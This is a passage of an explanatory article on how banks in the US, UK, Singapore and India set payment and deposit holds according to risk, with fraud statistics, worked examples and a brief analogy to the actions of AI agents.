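# How banks scale payment holds to risk, and how the method could apply to AI agents

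## What a hold is and why its length varies

When a customer sends a small sum to a landlord she has paid for years, the money usually arrives within seconds. If she sends a large sum to a stranger, her bank may delay the transfer for hours or days. A hold is a delay of this kind, either between when someone orders a transaction and when it takes effect, or between when money arrives and when the recipient can use it. A bank's hold schedule is the set of rules that determine which transactions are held and for how long.

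The two transfers differ in their stakes (how large the loss would be if the transaction proved harmful, and how hard it would be to reverse). They also differ in payee novelty, which is whether the customer has paid this recipient before and how recently she added the recipient to her account. Banks consider the account's history too, and how far a payment departs from what the customer normally does. A large first payment to a stranger is still usually legitimate, such as a deposit on a flat or the price of a used car. A hold on a legitimate transaction is called a false hold, and a bank that holds more payments to stop more fraud has to accept more false holds.

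### Four kinds of hold

Banks use the word "hold" for several different arrangements, the oldest of which applies to deposits. A customer who pays in a cheque may see the money in her balance before she can spend it, because the cheque writer's bank may still return it unpaid. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposed something similar for electronic transfers. Once an account had received more than a set amount in a year, further payments would arrive only as "shadow credit", which the account holder could not use until the bank was satisfied that the transaction was genuine.

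When the payer's bank delays an outgoing payment, the money stays with the bank, so the payment can be cancelled without the recipient's cooperation.

A waiting period after a change to the account applies to the account itself, so it can affect every payment made from it. According to the Reserve Bank of India, banks in Singapore may suspend or limit outgoing transactions for a period after a customer activates digital banking on a new device or resets important credentials. A thief who has stolen someone's login details is likely to take these steps first.

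The last kind of hold applies to sellers. A payment processor, the company that collects card payments for a shop, may keep the takings for a while before paying them out. It does this because buyers can dispute a card charge and have it reversed (a chargeback), and if the shop has closed or vanished by then, the processor may have to cover the refund itself.

Banks and processors usually hold a deposit or a seller's payout because they doubt the money or the person who wants it. A hold on an outgoing payment, however, is often meant to protect the person who has to wait, even though she may be the most annoyed by it.

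### Holds, refusals and identity checks

A refusal ends the transaction. An extra identity check, such as a one-time passcode or a face scan, tests whether the person placing the order is the account holder, and normally takes seconds. A hold changes only when the order takes effect. A bank can combine a hold with a check or a refusal, for instance by calling the customer during the wait and then refusing the payment.

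Designs differ most in what happens when the time runs out and nobody has acted. Under a payment delay that the Reserve Bank of India floated in the same paper, the transfer would go ahead unless the payer cancelled it. Shadow credit would go back to the sender if the recipient failed to satisfy the bank in time. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) reported a third design in November, from the central bank's later draft rules. Customers could name a trusted person to approve transfers above a threshold they chose, and the bank would reject the transfer if that person did not answer. Rejecting payments by default means somebody has to vouch for the good ones, which far outnumber the bad ones that somebody has to notice when payments are released by default.

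### Authorised push payment fraud

Outgoing holds mainly address authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives the victim into sending money. Identity checks do little against it because the bank's real customer enters her real password and approves the payment. "Push" means that the payer starts the transfer, whereas with a direct debit or a card charge the recipient pulls the money. The entry *authorised push payment fraud* in the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, covers two situations. In one, the payer means to pay somebody else, as when a home buyer sends her deposit to a criminal posing as her solicitor. In the other, the money reaches the intended recipient but the payer is deceived about its purpose, as when she pays into an investment fund that does not exist.

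The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British trade body for banks, records 248,070 such cases in 2025. Losses rose 19 per cent in a year to £576.4 million. The cases comprised 519,433 separate payments, about 94 per cent of which went through Faster Payments, the country's system for instant bank transfers.

These losses are hard to undo because the payments are fast and final. *UK Parliament on protecting consumers from economic crime* (2019), on the research blog Bentham's Gaze, called irrevocable payments "the wrong default". Money sent by Faster Payments generally reaches the recipient's account at once. A fraudster can then pass it through mule accounts, whose holders let criminals move funds through them, and every further transfer puts another bank between the victim and the money. The Reserve Bank of India writes that victims have few remedies afterwards, and that these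 are slow and recover little. It adds that card and merchant payments typically have a chargeback procedure, while transfers between accounts have nothing comparable.

British victims got back £354.3 million, or 61 per cent, of their 2025 losses. UK Finance's figure combines money retrieved from the receiving accounts with refunds from victims' own banks, so it is a poor measure of how much was retrieved.

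### How a hold prevents loss

A hold prevents a loss only if, before it runs out, the payer reconsiders, the bank investigates or new information arrives.

Reconsideration matters most in frauds that rush the victim. A typical caller claims to work for the victim's bank, says that criminals are attacking her savings, and tells her to move them to a "safe account". She has to believe the story only until the call ends. The Reserve Bank of India argues that fraudsters rely on urgency and continuous pressure, and that a delay before the money leaves breaks their control over the victim. During the delay, she may hang up or call a relative. The central bank's design would have let payers exempt an urgent payment or a known payee from the delay, and the bank concedes that a fraudster could talk the victim into using the exemption. Reconsideration also fails when victims have no doubts. According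 to UK Finance, people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead despite warnings.

An investigation can succeed even when the victim is convinced the payment is genuine. HM Treasury, in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), justified a British power to delay suspicious payments by saying that banks need time to contact the customer or relevant third parties. Those third parties might include the recipient's bank or the police. A case in UK Finance's report illustrates how a third party can help, although it involved a branch visit and no formal hold. Two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work and came back to their bank because the company wanted another £15,000. They had no contract and described the company as very pushy. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them. Staff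 would have had no chance to do this if the customers had made an instant transfer from a phone.

New information can come from people who know nothing about the held transaction. The bank a cheque is drawn on may return it unpaid. An account holder may get an alert about a device she never registered and call her bank before the waiting period ends. Another victim of the same fraudster may report the account that is about to receive the money. UK Finance describes a platform where banks share such reports in real time, which improves the chance of freezing stolen money in the receiving account. If the next victim's payment is still on hold, her bank can cancel it.

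A delay prevents nothing if none of these things can happen during it. Suppose a bank holds a fraudulent transfer from Saturday evening to Sunday evening but does not tell the customer, gives her no way to cancel, has no staff on duty and takes no reports from other banks. The fraudster still gets the money, a day later.

The time a useful event takes to happen varies enormously from one fraud to another. A victim of the "safe account" story may see through it within an hour of hanging up. Somebody who has bought nonexistent concert tickets will probably find out when they fail to arrive, which may take weeks. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 probably began well before then. No customer would tolerate a hold that long, so in those cases only the bank's own inquiry or a report from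 somebody else can uncover the fraud in time.

### One fixed delay

The simplest schedule gives every payment in a broad class the same wait. In 2019 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for a 24-hour delay on all first-time transfers through Faster Payments, to give people time to consider whether somebody was defrauding them (Finextra, *MPs call for backdated APP fraud reimbursements and faster payments delays*).

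The trouble with a uniform delay is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent. A one-hour hold on all of them then costs honest customers 9,999 hours of waiting for each fraudulent payment it catches, and some of those held frauds will go through anyway. The losses are also very unevenly spread, as these British figures for 2025 from UK Finance indicate (the last two columns come from dividing its totals):

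| Type of APP fraud | Cases | Total loss | Average loss per case | Payments per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase scam | 175,809 | £118.1m | about £670 | 1.5 |
| Investment scam | 14,893 | £221.5m | about £14,900 | 3.8 |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 6,016 | £55.5m | about £9,200 | 3.2 |
| Romance scam | 6,335 | £39.2m | about £6,200 | 9.7 |

Purchase scams make up 71 per cent of all cases and a fifth of the money, while investment scams make up 6 per cent of cases and 38 per cent of the money. A delay short enough for people who buy things from strangers online is unlikely to give a bank enough time to look into a fictitious investment fund, and a delay long enough for that would be far too long for someone buying a second-hand bicycle. In India, payments above 10,000 rupees account for about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 per cent of the value,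 according to the Reserve Bank of India. Holding smaller payments as well would inconvenience many people to protect the remaining 1.5 per cent.

Delaying only first payments leaves another gap. A typical romance scam involves about ten payments, and if they all go to one account, the rule holds the first and lets the rest through. The held payment may well be the smallest, because both romance and investment scams often begin with small sums.

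Holds also harm honest customers in ways that an average hides. An hour's delay to a birthday present hardly matters, but the same delay on the day of a house purchase might. The law firm Freshfields reports that the FCA warned against excessive friction in payments after observing that some firms, worried about fraud, froze too many accounts for too long without adequate explanation.

That warning can also be read as an argument for fixed rules, since the freezes it describes came from firms using their own judgement. A fixed delay is simple to state, and a customer who knows that first payments take a day can send the money a day early. The Reserve Bank of India expected people to struggle to understand why only some of their payments were delayed, and thought clear communication and consistent rules would be critical. A bank that holds payments according to how suspicious they look can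 also misjudge them, and a fraudster can coach the victim to make a payment look ordinary. A rule based only on whether the customer has paid the account before avoids both problems. However, a fraudster can tell the victim in advance that the bank delays everybody, and the wait then gives her no reason for alarm.

Governments have so far avoided a general delay. British law leaves payment firms to decide case by case, the Treasury minister Rachel Blake told Parliament in a written answer (Blake (2026), in *Payments*). India's April proposal was never fully uniform, since it exempted small sums and purchases from merchants, and Panda reports that the November draft dropped the payment delay and the shadow credit. The draft kept fixed waiting periods around account changes, such as the appointment of a new trusted person. A fixed rule seems sensible there because most customers rarely change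 such settings, so the wait seldom affects them, and the bank can tell that a change has occurred without estimating risk.

### Actions of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using software tools. It is built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. A person might ask an agent to arrange a trip or clear a backlog of invoices, and the agent then searches, writes, pays and changes files with little further instruction. Many of these actions are unlike an outgoing payment. If an agent reads a document or drafts a letter in a private folder, a person can discard the result before it affects anyone else. An action resembles a payment when it affects the outside world or when nobody can readily reverse it. Some actions, such as paying a supplier, are payments. Emailing a client is similar because the sender cannot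 undo it once the client has read the message, and so are publishing a web page and deleting the only copy of a database. Some actions are more like a change to an account. An agent that grants itself access to a new system, or adds a recipient to an approved list, moves no money and sends no message, but it makes later actions easier.

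## Hold lengths set by fixed rules

A bank can use a fixed rule to hold some transactions for longer than others, without judging how suspicious each one looks. The rule relies on facts the bank can observe, such as the size of a deposit, the age of an account or the date on which the customer added a payee. It sorts transactions into tiers, and every transaction in a tier gets the same hold length. A customer who knows the rule can usually work out the wait before she pays, which she cannot do when the hold depends on the bank's suspicions, as it does under Britain's power to delay payments.

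American law sets the longest time a bank may hold the money from a cheque, and the bank is free to release it sooner. Singapore's rules, and the one India considered, instead set a time that the customer has to wait.

### Deposited cheques in the United States

American banks follow Regulation CC, which implements the Expedited Funds Availability Act. A cheque may come back unpaid, so banks have good reason to wait before they release the money. The regulation limits how long they can wait.

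Banks must make money from cash deposits and electronic payments available on the next business day. The first $275 of a day's cheque deposits is generally due then too, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rest of the money from most cheques is due on the second business day after the deposit. An exception can extend the hold on most cheques by up to five business days, so the money is generally available by the seventh. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, gives these five-day and seven-day figures in *Are there exceptions to the funds availability (hold) schedule?*, and the second-day limit follows from them.

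There are six exceptions, and eCFR's *§ 229.13 Exceptions*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives their exact terms. Four of them depend on facts that a bank's computer can check:

- An account counts as new for its first 30 days, unless the customer already had another account at the bank for at least 30 days.
- A deposit counts as large if the customer pays in more than $6,725 in cheques on one banking day. The bank may add up the deposits in all her accounts, and it may apply the longer hold only to the excess.
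- A redeposited cheque is one that has already come back unpaid. The exception does not apply if the only fault was a missing endorsement or a date in the future, and that fault no longer exists.
- An account counts as repeatedly overdrawn if its balance was negative on six banking days in the past six months, or on two if the shortfall reached $6,725. Payments that would have made the balance negative count as well. The exception lasts until six months after the last overdraft.

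The other two cover emergencies, such as a war or a computer failure, and cheques that the bank has reasonable cause to think it cannot collect.

Suppose a customer hands a teller a $15,000 cheque on a Monday, and there are no public holidays that week or the next. The table shows how much the bank must release, and by when. A cashier's cheque is one that a bank writes on its own funds.

| Situation | Tuesday (business day 1) | Wednesday (business day 2) | Later |
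| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established account, ordinary cheque | $275 | $6,450 | $8,275 by Wednesday of the next week (business day 7) |
| Repeatedly overdrawn account, ordinary cheque | Nothing | Nothing | $15,000 by Wednesday of the next week (business day 7) |
| New account, cashier's cheque | $6,725 | Nothing more | $8,275 by Friday of the next week (business day 9) |
| New account, ordinary cheque | Nothing | Nothing | No deadline in the regulation |

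In the top row, the large-deposit exception covers only the $8,275 by which the cheque exceeds $6,725. The ordinary schedule still applies to the first $6,725, so $275 is due on Tuesday and the other $6,450 on Wednesday. If the customer wants cash, the bank may release some of the money more slowly, as long as it makes at least $550 available.

The exception limits the bank's losses because, while the excess is on hold, the customer can withdraw at most $6,725 against a cheque that may turn out to be worthless. A customer who repeatedly overdraws her account gets no such allowance, presumably because the bank would have to recover the money from her if the cheque were bad, and her account is often empty. The rules are strictest for someone who has just opened an account and pays in an ordinary cheque, since the regulation sets no deadline for releasing the money. The bank knows almost nothing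 about her, and she may have opened the account just to cash that cheque.

The exception for doubtful cheques is the only one of the six that requires real judgement about the individual cheque. The bank needs facts that would give a reasonable person a well-grounded belief that it cannot collect the money. It may not rely on the type of cheque or the class of person who deposited it, and it must keep a record of why it doubted the cheque. If the bank uses this exception without giving written notice at the time of the deposit, and the cheque turns out to be good, it either cannot charge the customer overdraft fees caused by the hold or, if a later notice told her she could ask for a refund, must return them on request. This puts part of the cost of a false hold on the bank, which is rare among the rules in this section.

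A bank that extends a hold under an exception generally has to tell the customer in writing how much it is holding, why, and when the money will be available, unless the exception is for new accounts or emergencies. The standard extensions are one business day for cheques drawn on the same bank, five for most other cheques, and six for deposits at another bank's cash machine. A bank can extend a hold further, but it must be able to show that the extra time was reasonable.

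The $6,725 threshold rises with inflation. It was $5,000 until July 2020 and $5,525 for the next five years. According to the Federal Register, the responsible agencies adjust it every five years in line with a consumer price index and round it to the nearest $25. An unadjusted threshold gets stricter over time because more ordinary payments exceed it as prices rise.

### Sellers' takings

Payment processors face a similar risk with shops, since buyers may reverse their card charges after the processor has paid the shop. A processor can hold all of a shop's takings for a few days, or hold a percentage of each sale for much longer (a rolling reserve).

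A payout delay and a reserve can withhold the same amount of a shop's cash but protect the processor against different things. Take a shop that sells $1,000 of goods a day. If the processor delays every payout by nine days, it always holds $9,000 of the shop's money. If it pays out 90 per cent at once and keeps the other 10 per cent for 90 days, the reserve grows by $100 a day and also levels off at $9,000. The delay holds the full amount of every sale from the past nine days but nothing from a sale made two months ago, whereas the reserve still holds a tenth of that older sale.

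The choice should therefore depend on how soon buyers are likely to complain. Someone who orders a lamp notices within days that it hasn't arrived, while someone who books a holiday for next summer may not discover a problem until then. A processor can also shorten the delay or shrink the reserve as a seller builds up months of sales with few disputes. A new business has no such record, so a rule based on account age and dispute history will hold more of its money when a delay hurts it most.

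### Rapidly emptied accounts in Singapore

Since 15 October 2025, under Singapore's best-known hold, seven major retail banks have delayed or rejected digital transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within 24 hours. The rule covers personal current and savings accounts holding at least S$50,000. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the hold as a "cognitive break" for victims who authorised the payment themselves and may realise the deception in time.

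The bank adds each new transfer to the withdrawals of the previous 24 hours. Suppose a customer has S$100,000 in an account and sends S$40,000 to a contractor in the morning, which goes through. In the afternoon she sends S$15,000 to her brother, bringing the total to S$55,000. The bank holds the S$15,000 for 24 hours or rejects it, and then does the same with any further transfer from the account, however small, unless an exemption applies. If the contractor was the fraudster, the hold came too late to stop the S$40,000 payment.

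The customer can cancel a held transfer during the 24 hours, and the money stays in her account. If she does nothing, the bank releases the transfer automatically. If she can't wait, she can ask the bank to verify it through a branch, a cash machine or its call centre, depending on what the bank offers. If the bank rejected the transfer, she has to verify it and then send it again. The bank keeps paying interest on held money, but the transfer arrives later, and she may have to pay a fee if the delay makes her miss a deadline.

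The exemptions cover recurring standing instructions, regular payments through GIRO (Singapore's direct debit system) and bills from organisations the bank recognises as billers. The rule does not cover withdrawals at branches or cash machines. Customers cannot exempt recipients of their choice. *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025) gives the customer's own safety as the reason. This makes sense, because a fraudster who can persuade someone to send her savings can probably persuade her to approve the recipient first.

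Some customers complained about this strictness in letters to *The Straits Times*, citing a hold on transfers to their own accounts at other banks and delays to genuine payments in general. According to Fintech News Singapore, the banks' association and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, gave two reasons in a joint reply. They said that a bank cannot confirm who owns an account at another bank, and that scammers had moved money through victims' own accounts before dispersing it. The second reason is stronger because it would still apply if banks could check each other's account holders.

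Because the rule measures the outflow as a share of the balance, an account with S$1 million in it can lose S$500,000 in a day without triggering the hold, since that is exactly half. An account with S$49,000 can be emptied without a hold because it is below the S$50,000 threshold. The banks say that a lower threshold could cause too many false alerts, and that their other fraud checks still cover smaller accounts. The rule applies to each account separately. If a customer has S$900,000 in one account and S$100,000 in another at the same bank, moving S$60,000 out of the smaller account triggers a hold, although that is only 6 per cent of her money at the bank.

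Those results make more sense if the aim is to stop people from losing most of their savings. Losing S$60,000 out of S$100,000 may do a person more harm than losing the same sum out of a million, and a rule based on a fixed amount would treat the two alike. A percentage also adapts to each customer without the bank having to study her habits. But it penalises people who empty an account for ordinary reasons, such as buying a home or moving savings to a bank that pays more interest.

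The association lets banks choose whether to hold or reject a payment, and expects their methods to vary. The customer can therefore predict when the rule will apply, but not fully how her bank will respond. The difference matters if she has a deadline, because a held payment eventually goes through without her doing anything.

### New payees and changed settings

The other wait in Singapore begins before any payment. DBS, one of the seven banks, describes it in *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions*. A customer who adds a transfer recipient cannot send that person money for 12 hours. The same wait applies if she raises her transfer limits or changes her email address or mobile number. An older, separate 12-hour period applies when she sets up a digital token, the feature that approves transactions from her phone.

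The Reserve Bank of India and DBS describe the 12-hour wait differently. The Reserve Bank describes it as a national minimum for new devices, reset credentials and first transfers to new payees, during which a customer's bank may suspend or limit all outgoing transactions. DBS's wait covers more changes but restricts less. Customers can still make transfers within their existing limits, and only the new recipient, higher limit or new contact details have to wait. DBS calls the period a regulatory feature, but its own page is the better guide to what its customers will experience.

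Three details of the DBS arrangement would be useful in almost any hold schedule. First, the wait applies only when a customer loosens her protection. If she lowers her transfer limit, the change takes effect immediately and cancels any pending increase, so a customer who gets a worrying alert can act at once. Second, the bank sends alerts and one-time passwords to the old phone number and email address during the wait, so a thief who has changed the contact details can't stop the real customer from receiving them. Third, a new request for a higher limit replaces any pending one and takes effect 12 hours after it is submitted, so a thief can't request a small increase and then swap in a large one just before the wait ends.

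These precautions give less protection to someone who is deceived into sending the money herself. The alerts go to the victim, who already knows about the new recipient because she added it at the fraudster's request. The 12-hour hold gives her time to think, which may be enough if the fraudster's story depends on panic. But a romance fraudster who has been writing to her for two months can ask her to add the account a day early.

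The two Singaporean waits can also add up. A DBS customer who adds a new payee and then sends them more than half of their savings may wait 12 hours before they can request the transfer and another 24 before DBS sends it. DBS tells customers to add recipients and raise limits at least a day in advance. Customers with an urgent payment above their limit can make it in person at a branch.

### India's one-hour proposal

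India came close to adopting a much broader rule. In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 or more by individuals, sole traders and partnerships. The payer's bank would provisionally debit her account, and she could cancel for any reason within the hour. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why, ask her to confirm it, and carry it out if she did.

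The central bank considered delaying the money at the recipient's end too, as a second line of defence. It suggested a delay only at the payer's end because that would be easier to implement.

The Indian proposal would have exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. The payer could also have waived the delay on an urgent payment herself, whereas a customer in a hurry in Singapore has to verify the payment with her bank. She could also have put a payee, such as her landlord, on a trusted list, after which none of her payments to that person would have been delayed.

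The proposal had better evidence for its threshold than for the length of its hold. Payments above ₹10,000 make up less than half of India's reported fraud cases but nearly all of the money involved. The central bank counted about 2.8 million reported frauds in 2025, worth roughly ₹229 billion. If its figures for the share of cases and money above the threshold apply to that year, frauds above the threshold averaged about ₹179,000 and those below it about ₹2,200.

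Raising the threshold from ₹10,000 to ₹50,000 would have left out only about another 6.5 per cent of fraud losses. The same Reserve Bank of India paper attributes 98.5 per cent of losses to frauds above ₹10,000 and nearly 92 per cent to frauds above ₹50,000. Whether the higher threshold would have been better depends on how many legitimate payments fall between the two amounts, and the paper gives no figure for those.

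The central bank justified the length of the hold by citing the "golden hour", the idea that the period just after a fraudulent payment is critical for stopping the money from being moved on. This supports acting quickly once somebody has reported a fraud, but it is much less useful for estimating how long a victim needs to become suspicious, which is what matters if the money has not left yet.

Bankers generally supported the delay but disagreed about the details. Business Standard's *Banks okay with RBI's payment delay proposal, seek easing of ₹10,000 cap* quoted one senior banker who called a delay a good idea and said of the threshold, "There is no scientific method to determine it." He suggested choosing a number, trying it and seeing what happened. Others thought ₹10,000 was too low. An industry source asked what would happen if scams moved to merchant payments, which the delay would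 not cover.

In The Telegraph's *Speed-safety tightrope*, another bank executive said the delay could not be universal, because nobody buying a mobile phone for more than ₹10,000 would want to wait an hour. The proposal already exempted purchases from merchants, so this objection applies mainly to phones bought from private sellers, where the risk of fraud is also higher. The executive's worry about cost is harder to answer, because banks would have needed new systems to queue payments, cancel them during the hour and settle them afterwards.

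The draft rules of 23 November 2026 omit the delay, and Panda reports no reason from the central bank. The published reactions do not explain the omission either, since some of the bankers who commented wanted the delay. T Rabi Sankar, then a deputy governor, had described it as an idea floated for feedback, according to Business Standard. A week after the draft appeared, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the safeguards that the central bank was exploring. The draft was open for comment until 14 December, so the rules could still change.

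The draft still includes a one-hour period, but it is now the time a trusted person has to approve a large transfer, for customers who sign up for that protection. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) notes that the April version was aimed at people aged 70 and over, while the new one is voluntary and open to everyone. The protection does not apply to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments by phone, so a fraudster could ask the victim to pay that way.

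The draft would also require a bank to cap the total a customer can send through a new digital payment channel in the first 24 hours after she turns it on. She could not change the cap during that time. The cap partly acts as a hold, because it lets small payments through immediately but makes a thief wait a day to send the rest.

Another proposal, a "stop switch", would let a customer block all her outgoing payments at once. ETV Bharat's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Disable Debit Transactions, Protect Bank Customers* (2026) reports that banks would have to impose a "reasonable cooling period", or some other precaution, before unblocking the account. The event that starts the wait is fixed, but each bank would choose how long it lasts. According to Business Standard's *'Stop switch', payment limits*, the safeguards would take effect on 1 July 2027, or earlier at banks that choose to adopt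 them.

### The schedules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Length | Main exemptions | Can the customer cancel or opt out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, most cheques | Any cheque deposit | Up to 2 business days | First $275, due the next business day | No, but the bank may release the money sooner |
| United States, large deposits | More than $6,725 in cheques in one banking day | Generally up to 7 business days | The first $6,725 | No, but the bank may release the money sooner |
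| United States, new accounts | First 30 days of the account | Up to 9 business days for the part of government and cashier's cheques above $6,725; no limit for ordinary cheques | Customers who already had an account at the bank for 30 days | No, but the bank may release the money sooner |
| Singapore, emptied accounts | More than half of an account of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | 24 hours, or rejection | Recurring payments, recognised billers, branches and cash machines | Can cancel, or verify an urgent payment with the bank; cannot exempt a payee |
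| DBS, new payees | Customer adds a recipient | 12 hours | Recipients already on the account | Can report an addition she did not make |
| India, April 2026 proposal, absent from the November draft | Transfer of ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | Merchants, recurring payments, cheques | Can cancel, and can exempt a payment or a payee herself |

All of these schedules have few tiers. Outgoing payments usually have two, held and not held, and even the American rules for cheques have only a handful. More tiers would fit the risk more closely, but customers would have more to remember and staff more to explain.

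With so few tiers, it matters how a rule treats amounts just over a threshold. Under the American rule on large deposits, the bank may extend the hold only on the amount above $6,725, so a customer who deposits $6,726 waits longer for just one dollar. Under Singapore's rule, if the customer with S$100,000 sends S$50,000, it arrives at once, but if she sends S$50,001, the bank delays or rejects the entire payment and those that follow it. Holding only the excess works for a deposit because the bank can release a cheque in parts. It suits an outgoing payment less well, since a seller who has received half the price of a car will probably not hand over the car.

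Most of the numbers are round: 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours, half the balance, ₹10,000. People remember round numbers but also tend to pay in them, so whether a threshold includes the exact amount can affect many transactions. The Reserve Bank of India wrote in one part of its paper that the delay would apply to payments exceeding ₹10,000 and in another that it would apply from ₹10,000, which left it unclear whether a payment of exactly ₹10,000 would be delayed.

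The hold lengths are round numbers, which also suggests that nobody worked them out from data on how quickly people recognise a fraud. Cheques are a partial exception, because the banking system establishes within days whether a cheque is good, and a regulator can set the hold to match that time. There is no similar process for establishing that a payer has been deceived.

The triggers are predictable as well, which helps people who plan ahead more than those with an unexpected hospital bill. Predictability also helps anyone who wants to stay just under a threshold.

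None of these countries relies on fixed rules alone. American banks can extend a hold when they have good reason to doubt a cheque, and the Indian proposal would have had banks question unusual payments during the hour. Singapore's banks can hold a transfer of any size if their fraud checks flag it, even when the account holds far less than S$50,000.

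## Holds placed on suspicion and the errors of risk scores

Unlike a fixed rule, the fraud checks that let a Singaporean bank hold a transfer of any size apply when something about a particular payment looks wrong. The bank stops the payment, makes enquiries, and then releases or refuses it. The length of the wait depends on how soon the bank gets an answer, but the law usually sets a maximum, as well as conditions the bank must meet before it may delay the payment.

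Those conditions call for a judgement about a single payment, but banks do not have enough investigators to look at every payment, so they use risk scores to choose which ones to review. A risk score is a number, assigned by a set of rules or a statistical model, that estimates how likely a transaction is to be harmful. Investigators can correct a score that was too high, but they never see a fraud that received a low score.

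### Britain's four-day limit

Regulation 86 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally gives a British bank until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the recipient's bank. Since 30 October 2024, an amendment has let the bank delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day. This applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer initiates, so it excludes direct debits and card payments that a shop initiates.

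The table gives the latest times for an order that arrives on a Monday or a Thursday, assuming no public holidays.

| Step | Order received on Monday | Order received on Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary payment reaches the recipient's bank | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
| The bank establishes grounds for suspicion | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
| The bank tells the payer about the delay | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
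| The bank releases or refuses the payment | End of Friday | End of Wednesday |

The regulation counts the extra time in business days, though press reports often describe it as 72 hours. A payment ordered on a Thursday can therefore wait five calendar days beyond its ordinary deadline.

The bank can extend the delay only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by somebody other than the payer. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) interprets reasonable grounds to suspect as more than speculation but less than knowledge, with an objective basis in fact. The bank cannot use this power if it suspects the payer of committing the fraud, although money-laundering law may then apply.

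The bank must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her. The FCA thinks the explanation should normally include the grounds for suspicion, so that she understands the risk. It also thinks the bank will probably need staff who can answer her questions by phone or in a branch. There are exceptions where telling her would be unlawful, or where the bank's enquiries lead it to suspect that she is part of the fraud.

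A British bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or a relevant third party and establish whether to make the payment. This power is narrower than Singapore's "cognitive break", which gives every affected customer 24 hours to think, even if nobody investigates. The British bank must pay as soon as its enquiries show that it should, and the FCA rules out a policy of always waiting until the fourth day. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but she cannot spend it.

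When a hold expires, the bank has to make the payment or refuse it. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious but had found nothing to support the suspicion. The FCA answered that delaying a payment does not change the grounds on which a bank may refuse it. A bank may refuse if paying would be unlawful or if its contract with the customer allows it to, so a suspicion that justifies a hold may still be too weak to justify a refusal.

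The bank is liable for any interest and charges that the customer incurs directly because of the delay, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. If the delay makes her late with a credit card bill, for example, the bank owes her the late fee and the interest, but not the profit on an investment she missed.

This gives the bank more reason to hold a suspicious payment than to release it. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud on Faster Payments, and the payer's and the recipient's firms normally split the cost equally. A fraud that the bank lets through may therefore cost it half the sum, while a false hold may cost it a late fee or nothing. The FCA's draft guidance acknowledged that the power was partly meant to save firms money by giving them time to block payments they would otherwise have to reimburse. The main restraints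 on needless holds are the requirement for reasonable grounds, the FCA's supervision and the chance that an annoyed customer will change banks.

### Why the FCA dropped its list of risk factors

The draft guidance of September 2024 listed circumstances that might make fraud more likely. One was a new payee combined with a payment purpose, size or frequency that did not fit the payer's normal spending. Another was a mismatch between the names on the order and the account, combined with a purpose or size that was unusual for the payer. The list also included a recipient who quickly passed money on without a clear reason, and a payer who would not explain what checks she had made.

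Most respondents who commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They said it omitted important types of fraud and would become outdated as criminals changed their methods. They also thought a firm might feel obliged to delay any payment that matched an item on the list, although the law leaves the decision to the firm. Other respondents wanted to keep the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments.

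The two camps expected the list to have opposite effects, and either could have been right. The list would lead to more holds if firms treated any one factor on it as enough to justify a hold, and to fewer if they treated it as the only acceptable grounds. The FCA replaced the list with principles, under which a firm should consider the circumstances of the individual payment, its own intelligence, the results from its fraud-detection software and what it knows about current frauds.

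The final guidance adds that an unusual payment "is not necessarily suspicious". Even customers with steady habits sometimes make unusual payments, and many others have erratic patterns for good reasons. An unusual payment is a reason for the bank to enquire further and then judge whether what it finds is suspicious.

Software can flag an unusual payment within a second. The bank then has until the end of the next business day to find something more specific, such as a false name or a story that resembles a known scam. If it finds nothing, the payment should arrive within the ordinary deadline.

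### Objections from payment firms

An independent committee that reviews the government's cost estimates sent back HM Treasury's first assessment of the power, then accepted a revised version that dealt satisfactorily with costs to business that the Treasury had not valued in money. Payment firms continued to complain about those costs. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments warned of late fees, damaged credit records, and businesses short of cash while banks investigate. The liability rule covers late fees, but it does little for a small business that cannot pay its staff, because that loss is neither interest nor a charge. Larger companies can agree with their bank that the power will not apply to them, but consumers, charities and the smallest businesses cannot.

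Other critics argued that better detection software would make delays unnecessary. Ryta Zasiekina, founder of the consultancy Concryt, said the best answer was systems that identify threats in advance. Better software would reduce the number of false holds, but a bank could refuse payments on its output alone only if it were extremely accurate. Until then, someone needs time to ask the customer what the payment is for.

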